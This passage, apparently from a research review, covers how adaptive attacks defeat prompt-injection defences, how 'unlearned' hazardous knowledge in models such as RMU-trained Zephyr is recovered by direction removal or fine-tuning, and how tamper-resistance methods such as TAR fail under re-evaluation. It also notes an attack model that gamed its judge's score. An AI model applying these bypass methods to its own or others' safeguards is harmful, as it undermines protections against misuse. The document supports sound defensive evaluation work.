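PIGuard did best among the filters, letting through 71 percent of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks an agent completed from 74 percent to 39 percent. MELON let through 76 percent of attacks on Llama 3.3 when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about its hidden summarising task, so 76 percent is the fairer figure for judging its claim.

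The search also received each filter's confidence score as feedback, which a real attacker might not have. Anyone can run a published filter and read its score, but Model Armor is a proprietary service. Participants in the human contest saw only what the agent did, and did not know whether a defence was present. They still produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, 123 on filters in the strictest setting and 69 on MELON.

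On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. The comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75 percent, and the search beat the other two. Success rates per attempt can hide such failures. For MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of submissions that worked rounds to 0.0 percent, so a developer using that share as the metric would have reported an excellent score even though contestants beat every challenge.

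### Dates and delays for the twelve

| Defence | Family | Public by | Best adaptive result | Delay to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | training | February 2024 | every case tested | 20 months |
| Spotlighting | prompt | March 2024 | over 95% | 19 months |
| RPO | prompt | June 2024 at the latest | 98% | 16 months or more |
| Circuit breakers | training | June 2024 | 100% | 16 months (1 to 2 with the weights) |
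| Prompt Sandwiching | prompt | October 2024 at the latest | over 95% | 12 months or more |
| Protect AI detector | filter | 2024 | 94% | 9 to 21 months |
| PromptGuard 2 | filter | April 2025 | 99% | 6 months |
| Data Sentinel | secret | May 2025 at the latest | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task | 5 months or more |
| Meta SecAlign | training | July 2025 | 96% | 3 months |
| PIGuard | filter | July 2025 at the latest | 71% | 3 months or more |
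| MELON | secret | July 2025 at the latest | 95% | 3 months or more |
| Model Armor | filter | 2025 at the latest | 90% | unknown |

Entries marked "at the latest" are dated from conference papers or later versions, so the first public version may be older. The error can be several months. Nasr and colleagues cite a November 2024 version of RPO, but Zou and colleagues had already discussed the method in June.

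The true delay may also be shorter for some of the prompt-injection defences, because in March 2025 Qiusi Zhan and colleagues reported adaptive attacks that bypassed eight defences against injection through outside data. Every delay ends on the same day, so the range from 3 to 20 months reflects only when each defence came out.

The study's main contributors included Chawin Sitawarin, who helped design StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff, who wrote the guide to Prompt Sandwiching that the study cites. Their involvement is to their credit, and it fits the study's advice that people who propose a defence should try to break it by hand, because they are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

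### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Each of these rates depends on judging whether an answer was harmful or an agent obeyed the attacker. With thousands of answers to grade, researchers usually use another language model or a simple program, and both make mistakes.

HarmBench's judge is a trained classifier. Schwinn and Geisler checked samples of its verdicts by hand and found one answer wrongly called harmful and three of 20 supposed failures wrongly called harmless. Their attack had also produced other harmful answers to the request behind the false alarm, so their 100 percent success rate was probably not inflated. But a judge that misses three in 20 would make a defence with a low real success rate look better than it is.

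An attacker that learns from the judge's score creates a worse problem, because it can learn to raise the score without breaking the defence. Nasr and colleagues saw this with StruQ, where their reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by exploiting language models' tendency to echo repeated text. They checked every attack in the study by hand to make sure that none exploited a weakness in the scoring. They also warn that safety classifiers are themselves machine-learning models, so an attacker can fool them in the same ways as the model they grade.

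Rule-based checks can also be wrong. AgentDojo uses a program to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. In the human contest the program sometimes got this wrong, so the organisers had people rule on appeals. Contestants had a reason to appeal only when the program had denied them a success, so appeals could not correct cases where it had counted a failed attack as a success.

### Defences and tests in 2026

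*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that browse websites for a user. The attacker controls a pop-up on a page and knows how the defence works, but cannot access its weights and may query the defended agent at most ten times per page. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes a harmful action, such as downloading a file or typing into a fake login form, before the defence raises an alarm. Attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time, averaged over 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links.

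But the fixed version of the same attack already succeeded against undefended agents 92.0 and 89.3 percent of the time, and most defences did not lower those rates. Several of the same defences had cut the success rate almost to zero on an older benchmark, where the pop-ups' malicious purpose is stated openly. Hiding that purpose was enough to defeat them, without adapting the attack to any particular defence.

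Adaptive attacks were more successful against the few defences that had seemed to work. With SnapGuard, for example, the fixed attack succeeded 15.9 percent of the time on agents that receive the list of buttons and links, while the adaptive attack succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. The lower rate was largely due to the design of the test pages. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check on how complex the screenshot looked, and the pages happened to have plain borders that set it off.

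Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their own attack pages, and its rate fell to 0 percent on both kinds of agent. The comparison figures show that this test used the fixed attack, which nobody had yet adapted to the retrained detector. The retrained detector also raised false alarms on 38.9 percent of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 76.7 percent for the other, up from 1.1 percent, so few people would keep it switched on.

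He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more promising result in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They tested seven earlier defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and averaged the success rate of the strongest attack on each. The average was 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. They attribute the increase to defences that check whether text looks like an attack, since an attacker can always reword it. Their defence, RETA, trains the agent to check whether its next action follows from what the user wanted, which the attacker cannot rewrite. To train it, they had a second model generate attacks and rewarded that model for finding new strategies, because an attacker rewarded only for success keeps repeating the first one that works.

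Across six adaptive attacks, RETA kept the average attack success rate at 2.92 percent on Qwen3-4B and 3.75 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, and no single attack exceeded 7.5 percent. RETA's designers ran these tests themselves, on 40 cases per model. A rate of 7.5 percent is therefore three successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 percent.

The attacks also appear to have been weak. The same six attacks had average success rates of only 32.1 and 14.2 percent against the undefended models, on cases that He and colleagues had selected for being vulnerable. Against Meta SecAlign they averaged 12.5 and 5.0 percent, while Nasr and colleagues had reached 96 percent against it on a larger model. RETA's claim has not been refuted, but no strong outside attacker has tested it. Its designers report one failure in which the model correctly described an injected instruction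 as untrustworthy and then carried it out.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences by hiding three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and having an adaptive attacker try to extract them. The attacker saw only the chatbot's replies and had up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets, as did a filter on incoming messages. A simple program that checked outgoing replies and blocked any containing pieces of the hidden instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts.

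Part of this is well supported. A prompt cannot persuade a fixed rule outside the model to stop working, and the rule only has to recognise a short list of known strings. The run also shows why the number of attempts matters. Repeating the security rules before and after the user's message led to leaks in only 0.4 percent of cases over 25 rounds, and those leaks were trivial. The same defence collapsed at round 277, so a test that stopped after 250 attempts would have given it a good score.

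The score of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it looks. The output filter and the program that scored the leaks both searched replies for exact pieces of the hidden text. The filter was therefore built to block any reply that the scorer would have counted as a leak, so a score of zero was close to guaranteed. Neither program would have detected a secret disclosed in reworded or encoded form, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested the defences on only one model and only in single-message conversations. The total number of attempts is unclear as well, since they describe six runs of 5,000 attempts each, which makes 30,000. Several of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing and that the paper recommends. Their results show that the filter stops exact copies of known secrets, which is useful but much narrower than stopping leaks.

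Another approach limits what an agent can do instead of judging what it reads. In systems such as CaMeL, the agent plans its actions before it sees any outside material, so a planted instruction cannot add a step to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because most of their attacks would have failed by design, and He and colleagues left them out because current benchmarks cannot compare them fairly with other defences. The restriction makes agents less useful, because an agent that must plan in advance cannot do a job whose next step depends on what an email says, and people want agents for many such jobs.

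## Unlearning of hazardous knowledge, 2023 to 2026

Defences against jailbreaks mostly leave a model's knowledge in place and try to keep the model from revealing it. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove certain knowledge. If it works, an attacker who gets past the model's refusals still cannot obtain that knowledge, because the model no longer has it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented this as the advantage of unlearning over refusal training.

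Unlearning ideally produces a model indistinguishable from one trained without the hazardous material. Retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive to do on request, so researchers edit the trained model and then need evidence that the knowledge is gone. They usually measure the model's accuracy on questions about the subject, but a model can score badly either because it has lost the knowledge or because it still has the knowledge and no longer uses it when questions are asked in that form.

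An early dispute over unlearning concerned the Harry Potter novels. In October 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich published a method for making a language model forget them. They estimated what the model would have written had it never seen the novels, and trained it on those estimates. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, re-examined the result in February 2024, between four and five months later. Lynch and colleagues recovered the information in several ways, including, as Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, by changing the format of the questions. They also found that classifiers reading the model's internal state could extract the knowledge about as well after unlearning as before. Ordinary users can also change the format of a question, so the refutation applies to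 them too.

### The WMDP benchmark and its method

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in March 2024, is a set of four-choice questions, written by experts, on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark* gave a total of 4,157 questions, and the peer-reviewed version gives 3,668. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge because a public list of questions about building weapons would help attackers. They cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, borders on it or forms one component of it. The team held back 122 biology questions that it judged too sensitive to publish, and used them as a private test.

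Li and colleagues released an unlearning method with the benchmark. The first version of the paper named it CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), and later versions have a revised form named RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Like circuit breakers, which extended the idea three months later, it works on the model's internal state. Let h(x) be the original model's activations at one chosen layer when it reads a text x, and h′(x) the activations of the copy in training. CUT makes the sum of two numbers small:

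for hazardous text: ‖h′(x) − (h(x) + c·v)‖²

for ordinary text: α · ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖²

The training loss has two terms. One keeps the model's activations on ordinary text, taken from Wikipedia, as they were. The other pushes its activations on hazardous text in a direction v. To find v, the researchers told the original model in one sentence that it was a novice in a topic such as bioterrorism and in another that it was an expert, then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. The trained model should then process hazardous text as a novice would.

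RMU no longer steers the model toward the activations of a novice. Its target on hazardous text is c·u, where c is a constant and u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training. This target does not represent ignorance of biology. The model learns to recognise hazardous text and scramble its own activations in response, but the formula does not require it to lose what it knows.

CUT lowered accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions to near the 25 percent expected from guessing. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent in biology and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent in cybersecurity. On the larger Yi-34B, biology accuracy fell from 76.3 to 30.9 percent. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, whereas three older unlearning methods either left the hazardous scores much higher or damaged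 the model badly. However, CUT also sharply reduced accuracy in neighbouring subjects. Zephyr's accuracy on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4 to 22.9 percent, and Yi's accuracy on computer security fell from 84 to 46 percent.

Besides measuring accuracy, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from the activations, on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran GCG, the gradient attack on prompts, against Yi-34B. It broke the original model's refusals in under 50 steps, but still drew only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. Accuracy fell about as far on the 122 private questions as on the public ones. They concluded that CUT "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". The GCG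 evidence was thin, since it rested on two prompts, one for each subject.

The paper that introduced CUT also reports a test that the method failed. After unlearning with CUT, Mistral-7B regained the lost accuracy when it was fine-tuned on cybersecurity material. The paper acknowledges that CUT does not prevent relearning in models whose weights are public. However, it is inconsistent about which texts were used for fine-tuning, which affects what the result means. According to the main description, they were ordinary computing texts on subjects such as databases and operating systems, but according to the caption to the results, they were the hazardous texts. If they were the hazardous texts, the model may simply have learned the material again, whereas if they were ordinary texts, the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

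Li and colleagues did not treat this failure as fatal because their threat model assumed a company that keeps the weights on its own servers. A customer may send prompts and even fine-tune the model through the company's interface, but the company applies unlearning after that fine-tuning and before it serves the model, so an attacker with only a customer's access never gets to fine-tune an unlearned model. They also warned that benchmarking on WMDP alone may create "a false sense of model safety".

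### Getting the knowledge back

The first contrary evidence came within months. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in June 2024, described how fine-tuning on a small amount of loosely related data reversed unlearning. Public medical articles, for example, were enough to bring back harmful output.

In July 2024 Arditi and Chughtai (2024) published *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, a note on a few days' work with the released RMU version of Zephyr. On hazardous prompts, the model's activations jumped in size at layer 8, exactly where RMU's training had pushed them. The two researchers called the added vector "junk". They estimated its direction d by running the original and the unlearned model on the same prompts and subtracting one average activation from the other. Then they removed that direction while the model ran, replacing each activation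 a with

a − (a·d)d

where d has length 1. This deletes whatever part of a points along d and leaves the rest alone. The gibberish stopped. The model regained about 71 percent of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions and 45 percent on the cybersecurity questions. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU had a shallow part, which their edit undid, and a deeper part, which it did not. Their example answers support some caution about the recovery, because the repaired model wrote fluently about an influenza mutation and got the answer wrong where the original model had got it right.

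The deeper part shrank two months later. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, removed a separate direction at each layer instead of the same one everywhere. On WMDP-Bio, the original Zephyr scored 64.4 percent and the RMU version 29.9 percent. With the directions removed, the RMU version scored 64.7 percent. At least for biology, then, the remainder that Arditi and Chughtai had put down to deep unlearning came from a weaker attack. (Florian Tramèr, who had led the 2020 tests of thirteen image defences, was one of the researchers.)

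Before testing, they decided that unlearning fails if even one attack recovers substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by changing them with data that carries little or no information about the forgotten subject. They then applied the same attacks to NPO, another unlearning method, and to DPO, a standard form of safety training, which they used to teach the model to refuse the hazardous questions. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

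| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading the answer off the best single layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 texts from general biology | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous texts | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing activation directions | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| An optimised opening to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
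| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

Fine-tuning on ten texts gave the strongest evidence that the knowledge had been in the model throughout. It restored nearly all of the missing accuracy on 1,273 questions about dangerous biology. The texts were biology papers from the part of the WMDP data that excludes the hazardous topics, so they could not have taught the model the answers.

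In Łucki and colleagues' tests, RMU did better than refusal training against only one attack, the logit lens, which reads the answer off a single layer. This worked on the refusal-trained model but hardly at all on RMU. In its designers' own tests, RMU had also withstood probes, the standard GCG attack and private questions. But it did worse than refusal training, which it was supposed to improve on, against every attack that changed the model or its activations. RMU preserved general ability better. It lowered the model's MMLU score by one point, compared with more than eight for DPO and six for NPO. The damage NPO did to general ability makes its greater resistance to attack harder to credit.

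GCG failed in the original tests for a reason that resembles the obfuscated gradients of image classifiers. Standard GCG adds text after the question and follows gradients through the model. RMU adds noise to the activations as soon as the model detects hazardous content, and that noise disrupts the search. Łucki and colleagues put their optimised text before the question, so that the model would not detect the hazardous content, and gave more weight in the search to the early part of the prompt. Text tuned on only six questions raised accuracy on the whole test from 29.9 to 53.9 percent. Finding such text requires access to the weights, but anyone who can prompt the model can then use it.

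However, a model can score higher on WMDP after an attack without giving the attacker useful answers. The score is based only on the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. Łucki and colleagues found that some of their prompts restored the model's ability to hold a conversation, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prompts that recovered the most accuracy did not always restore that ability. The benchmark, which understated danger before an attack, can therefore also overstate it afterward.

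### Retraining on some facts to test others

The Mistral test did not show whether the model had retained the material or learned it again. In October 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a five-step test that distinguishes the two.

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years in which unconnected events happened.
2. Divide them at random into a training group T and a validation group V.
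3. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the facts in T only.
5. Score the model on V, which the fine-tuning did not touch.

If the unlearning erased the facts, studying T should not help with V. If it only taught the model to hold these facts back, training on T can undo the habit, and the facts in V come out as well. To put a number on this, Deeb and Roger give the original model the same extra training and define

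recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

Suppose a model knows the dates of 785 events, each tested with a four-choice question. The tester splits them into 628 events for retraining (T) and 157 for testing (V), the sizes that Deeb and Roger used. After unlearning, the model answers 47 of the 157 questions in V correctly, or 30 percent, which looks like success. After retraining on T, it answers 113 correctly. The original model, retrained the same way, answers 126 correctly. The recovery rate is 113/126, or 90 percent.

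A model that knew nothing would still guess about 39 of the 157 correctly, which would count as a recovery rate of 31 percent. Subtracting those guesses from both counts gives 74/87, or 85 percent, a fairer estimate of how much hidden knowledge came back in this example.

The method depends on the facts in T and V being independent, which is hard to arrange. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with an invented family in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. A model that has forgotten that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child can still deduce it if it remembers that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. They tested four unlearning methods, including the Harry Potter method, on such networks of facts. The methods either left enough behind for the deduction or destroyed more than 20 percent of the unrelated facts. Several WMDP questions also draw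 on the same information, so Deeb and Roger could not use the benchmark unchanged and made a version without the overlaps.

The tests covered three unlearning methods: RMU, one that trains the model to do badly on the forbidden facts and well on everything else, and one that trains it on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate after retraining was at least 88 percent for all three methods, counting only cases where unlearning had reduced the model's other performance by no more than 5 percent. Allowing far more damage did not help much. In one series of tests, RMU was applied so strongly that the model's general accuracy fell to 25 percent, the level of guessing, and retraining still recovered the forgotten dates. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released.

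The results have a margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points, because V contains 157 questions and each test ran twice. Deeb and Roger also chose the training settings that scored best on V, which slightly inflates the measured recovery. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a result of 88 percent.

Deeb and Roger also trained the model on invented people with random birthdays, then tried to make it unlearn them. RMU again hid the birthdays without removing them, but this time the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35 percent, close to what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from brief extra training is stored less deeply and is easier to remove. They did not test this further, but it is relevant to any unlearning benchmark that teaches a model made-up facts in order to remove them.

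A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that facts were removed than a high rate is that they remained. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on the facts in T might not recover those in V, even if the model still contained them all. Deeb and Roger tested a mild version of this by training a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others from the same list. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35 to 83 percent. The researchers say their test is stricter than earlier ones but do not claim that passing it proves removal.

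### Why the probes found nothing

Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, much the same design as retraining on T. The probes recovered almost none of the hazardous knowledge, while retraining recovered almost all of it.

The difference is that a probe only reads the activations the model produces, while fine-tuning changes the weights. After RMU, the model responds to hazardous questions by adding a large, unrelated vector to its activations, so the later layers compute nonsense and contain no answer for a probe to read. Once fine-tuning stops the model from adding the vector, those layers receive sensible input again and produce the answer as they did before.

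To save memory, Li and colleagues' unlearning method, RMU, calculated the training signal at one layer and adjusted only that layer and the two before it. Every other layer was identical to the original model's, so it still held whatever knowledge it had stored. When probes could not find the answers in the model's activations, Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the weights no longer held the knowledge. Deeb and Roger argue that probes are too weak to detect information in the weights, and cite RMU as an example because people could jailbreak a model on which probes failed.

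### How long the claims lasted

Those jailbreaks matter for dating the discovery because they fall within the threat model that Li and colleagues had set. The August 2024 study, in which people jailbroke models over several turns of conversation, included RMU among its targets. Its lead author, Nathaniel Li, had also led the WMDP paper, so the clearest refutation of RMU's protection against typed messages came partly from RMU's own designers, five months after that paper.

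| Claim | Made | Contradicted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has forgotten the Harry Potter novels | October 2023 | February 2024 | 4 to 5 months |
| Attackers who type cannot get the hazardous knowledge from an RMU model | March 2024 | August 2024 | 5 months |
| RMU does not merely hide the knowledge | March 2024 | June to September 2024 | 3 to 6 months |

The table has no row for attackers who have the weights and fine-tune the model, because the designers disclosed that failure themselves and the delay is therefore zero. Deeb and Roger's October result came a month after Łucki and colleagues had recovered the full biology score, so its value lies in its method, which can be reused to test later claims.

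One of the WMDP researchers replied to the July note that the paper had concentrated on customers who fine-tune through a company's interface. The researcher wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning, and thought "circuit breaking" might describe it better. That change would have been good for the term "unlearning". Other researchers have since tried to train safeguards that survive fine-tuning, accepting that the weaker kind of protection needs a different test.

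### Measuring forgetting in 2026

Two years later, researchers were still using WMDP and low scores on material that models were meant to forget. Two methods from 2026 are too few to describe the field, but they differ in how accurately their scores can be interpreted.

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, present GUARD-IT, a system that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It compares each incoming question with a small library of forbidden topics and rotates the model's activations away from a topic only if the question is close enough to it. They state that the forgotten content stays in the parameters and that they intend the method for models whose weights the provider keeps private. Their claim therefore doesn't cover an attacker who fine-tunes the model, so retraining on T could not refute it. They tested the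 system with seven families of jailbreak, ten successive requests to forget, and quantization, which means rounding the weights to save memory. They report that quantization can partly undo unlearning that edits the weights, even with no attacker involved.

The main evidence for GUARD-IT comes from TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors whom researchers first teach to a model and then try to remove. TOFU compares the edited model's answers with those of a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors, and counts the two as indistinguishable if a statistical test gives a p-value above 0.05. On the smallest of the three Llama models, GUARD-IT passed with 0.77 when it had to forget 1 percent of the authors, but failed with 0.0014 when it had to forget 5 percent. Even the 0.77 means only that the test did not find a difference. TOFU's facts also enter the model through fine-tuning, and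 Deeb and Roger found such knowledge easier to remove than knowledge from the original training.

In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) find the neurons behind a model's unsupported statements and train gates that turn those neurons down. Each gate replaces a neuron's output a with a(1 − γ), and all the original weights stay frozen. Anyone with the full model could therefore restore the original without fine-tuning, by setting every γ to zero. The researchers call their method approximate and accept that the same knowledge may exist elsewhere in the model. Their appendix includes tests that try to recover the content, but their abstract leads with the scores, including "the strongest forgetting" on what they call the WMDP auxiliary task, with 14.2 on economics.

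Despite its name, the task contains no hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues had added it for practising unlearning methods, and it consists of MMLU exam questions in economics, law and physics. CUT had lowered the economics score from 60.2 to 29 percent. If 14.2 is also the percentage of four-choice questions answered correctly, ignorance does not explain it, because a model that knew no economics would get about 25 percent right and, on several hundred questions, would almost never score as low as 14 by chance. Something is steering the model away from the right answers, either a bias towards letters that are seldom correct or some remaining knowledge of which answer to avoid. Both would improve the metric, although neither is forgetting.

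Neither abstract reports accuracy after retraining on related facts, the test that Deeb and Roger recommended in 2024 for any method that claims to remove knowledge. The omission is reasonable for GUARD-IT, which makes no such claim. For methods that do, researchers already knew by the end of 2024 that a model could score low on the questions it was meant to forget while having forgotten almost nothing.

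## Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning, 2024 to 2026

A company that keeps its model on its own servers controls who trains it, so it can partly tolerate the finding that fine-tuning undoes unlearning. A developer who publishes the weights has no such control. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that access rules cannot apply to weights that anyone can download, and that people who run the model themselves can bypass any filter on its inputs or outputs. That leaves only safeguards inside the weights, and the usual one, refusal training, breaks down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly on a small batch of examples.

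### TAR: training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, August 2024) proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Its threat model covers attackers who have the weights and a limited budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. It excludes jailbreaks and attackers with the resources to train a comparable model.

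The method starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this is a relative of RMU that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward random vectors. Two nested loops then try to make the safeguard durable. The inner loop plays the attacker and fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. The outer loop measures how the attacked model behaves and adjusts the weights from before the attack, so that the next simulated attack does worse. The outer loop runs 750 times. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that make this sum small:

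λ₁ · average over attacks of [ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

L_TR is small when the attacked model is still safe, L_retain is small when the model keeps its ordinary abilities, and the two λ values weight the two terms.

When Tamirisa and colleagues set the tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, to reward a high error for the attacker, the model learned to make that error jump in the first few steps and left it low afterwards. They then rewarded entropy instead, which is highest when the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens. With this change, the simulated attacker made no progress at any step.

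TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 attack configurations in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity, which ran for 500 steps by default. The undefended model answered 70.5 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The attacks raised the score from 28.1 to 35.2 percent on average with TAR, and from 31.2 to 64.9 percent with RMU.

An average is a poor summary of a security test, because an attacker needs only one configuration that works. Twenty attacks that leave the score at 28 percent and six that restore it to 60 percent would also average about 35. Tamirisa and colleagues did publish the result of each attack, and disclosed that TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates (step sizes) not used in its training. TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on general exams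 by 10.6 percentage points on average. A second version of TAR, meant to preserve refusals, was much less effective. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for ordinary refusal training.

Some of the attacks were not held out either. One type had broken an early version of TAR, so the team added a short form of it to the inner loop. The model's score after the longer form of that attack then fell from 58.7 to 29.7 percent, and its average score across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 percent. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that weak spots can be patched. It also suggests that TAR's protection depends on which attacks its designers thought to simulate.

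### Running the same attacks again

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps under 28 attacks, which was more than the later version claimed. On 10 December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which re-evaluated TAR and RepNoise, another defence from that year. RepNoise pushes a model's internal representations of harmful answers toward noise. Its designers had reported that the model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

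Qi and colleagues first repeated the RepNoise evaluation with the original code, model and settings, and got the original numbers. That code always presented the training examples in the same order. They then ran each attack five times, shuffling the examples with a different random seed each time. The published figures fell within the range of the five runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the most successful attack left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

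TAR showed the same pattern. Qi and colleagues took three 1,000-step attacks from the TAR paper and ran each one five times with the official code. The paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third brought biology accuracy back to about 45 percent. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60 percent. The original measurements were therefore real, but outcomes varied widely between runs, and an attacker can rerun an attack.

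Other small changes also weakened the defences:

- Replacing the designers' own training code with a standard library made attacks on both defences more stable and more successful.
- A different learning-rate schedule made an unreliable attack on TAR succeed consistently.
- Training on permitted biology texts largely restored TAR's score on the hazardous questions, as it had for RMU.
- Putting the questions in the model's normal chat format raised the first released TAR model from about 25 percent to over 45 percent, with no training at all.

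The learning-rate result also explains part of how TAR worked. In some attacks, the gradients in the first few steps were so large that they probably wrecked the model's weights, and the attacker's error shot up. Once the schedule kept those steps stable, the error mostly fell smoothly. The early instability resembles the exploding gradients that had made some image-classifier defences look strong. The jump in error is also close to the one Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid when they chose their loss.

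Tamirisa and colleagues investigated and found two faults. The data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of hazardous material, which explained the weakness to the chat format. They released a second model without that weakness. The second fault was that a software library had replaced the random seeds they set with a default, so the test attacks presented the data in orders already used in TAR's training. After they corrected this, protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000, as Qi and colleagues had found. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

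The original claim therefore lasted about four months. The revised claim is a new one, and the 1,000-step attacks do not contradict it.

Qi and colleagues also found a gap in how the TAR paper had measured usefulness. The paper relied mainly on MMLU, where they saw the second TAR model lose about 11 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model's score fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent because it often produced nonsense. It also gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" On HEx-PHI, a test of general harmful requests, the share it complied with rose from 4.3 to 18.8 percent.

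### A search for the worst case

Qi and colleagues had examined two defences in detail. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a standard test that anyone can apply to a new defence. It cites a review which found that research on these defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred.

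They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. The attacks included fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data and direct manipulation of the model's internal representations. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on a general exam had dropped by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search can produce models that agree to everything but can do little. Qwen3-8B's exam score, for example, fell from 59 to 18 percent when the search ran without it.

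StrongREJECT, the safety metric in these tests, rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the designers of the defences. TAR had the lowest worst-case score of the defences, 0.12 below the undefended model, but it got only about 18 percent on the general exam before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, reduced the harm done by fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference against deliberate attacks.

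Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves, on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. To address the possible objection that they had used default settings, they tuned two of the defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a much weaker attacker with at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data. Tuning helped in some cases. It lowered Booster's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, every version still scored at least 0.82. Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers and may be useful against them.

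*TamperBench* concentrates on refusals, so its results do not settle whether TAR keeps hazardous knowledge inaccessible for 500 steps. Hossain and colleagues also did not test models trained from the start on data that excluded hazardous material.

### Attacks that need no training

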